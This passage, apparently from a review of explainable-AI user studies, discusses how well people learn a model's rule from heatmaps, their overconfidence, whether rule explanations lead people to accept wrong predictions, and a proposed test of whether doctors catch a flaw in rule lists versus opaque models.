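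| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than with perfect heatmaps, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, most people could not describe the rule. Of the 23 in that group who predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, 12 described it correctly, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some people may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, since a pattern in a wavy line is hard to describe.

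Baer and colleagues had no group that saw a written rule, though their results seem to support showing people one. "A peak in the marked stretch means class A" states what most participants failed to discover. But the researchers made the AI follow a rule that fits in a sentence, and a real neural network may not have such a rule.

Their participants also overestimated their understanding. With the 55% heatmaps, 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although average accuracy was barely above chance.

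### Do rules make people accept wrong predictions?

A clear rule could make a wrong prediction look well founded, but none of these experiments shows that it does. Cau and Spano included three wrong predictions, where rules could have misled people, but all the significant effects of explanations they report concern counterfactuals. With about 48 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect of rules. They also cite a 2023 study of stock trading by Cau and others, in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when it gave similar examples than when it gave rules or attributions. That suggests rules are less misleading than examples, but it doesn't show whether they are more misleading than no explanation. Rules might also make people more confident without reliably making them more accurate, as some versions of Shapley values did.

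There is even less evidence about rule models themselves. The rules in both loan studies came from Anchors and described an opaque model. Lage and colleagues used invented rules, and Fürnkranz and colleagues presented learned rules to people in pairs, not as a complete model making decisions. Bell and colleagues included a decision tree that made its own predictions, but they asked people to predict its output, not to find its mistakes.

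Finding mistakes matters most in Rudin's argument and in the asthma case. Researchers could test how well people find them by building a rule list and an opaque model with the same dangerous flaw, giving the opaque model a post-hoc explanation, and counting how many doctors notice the flaw in each. They could repeat the test with people who have no medical training, who might accept the asthma rule because they can read it.
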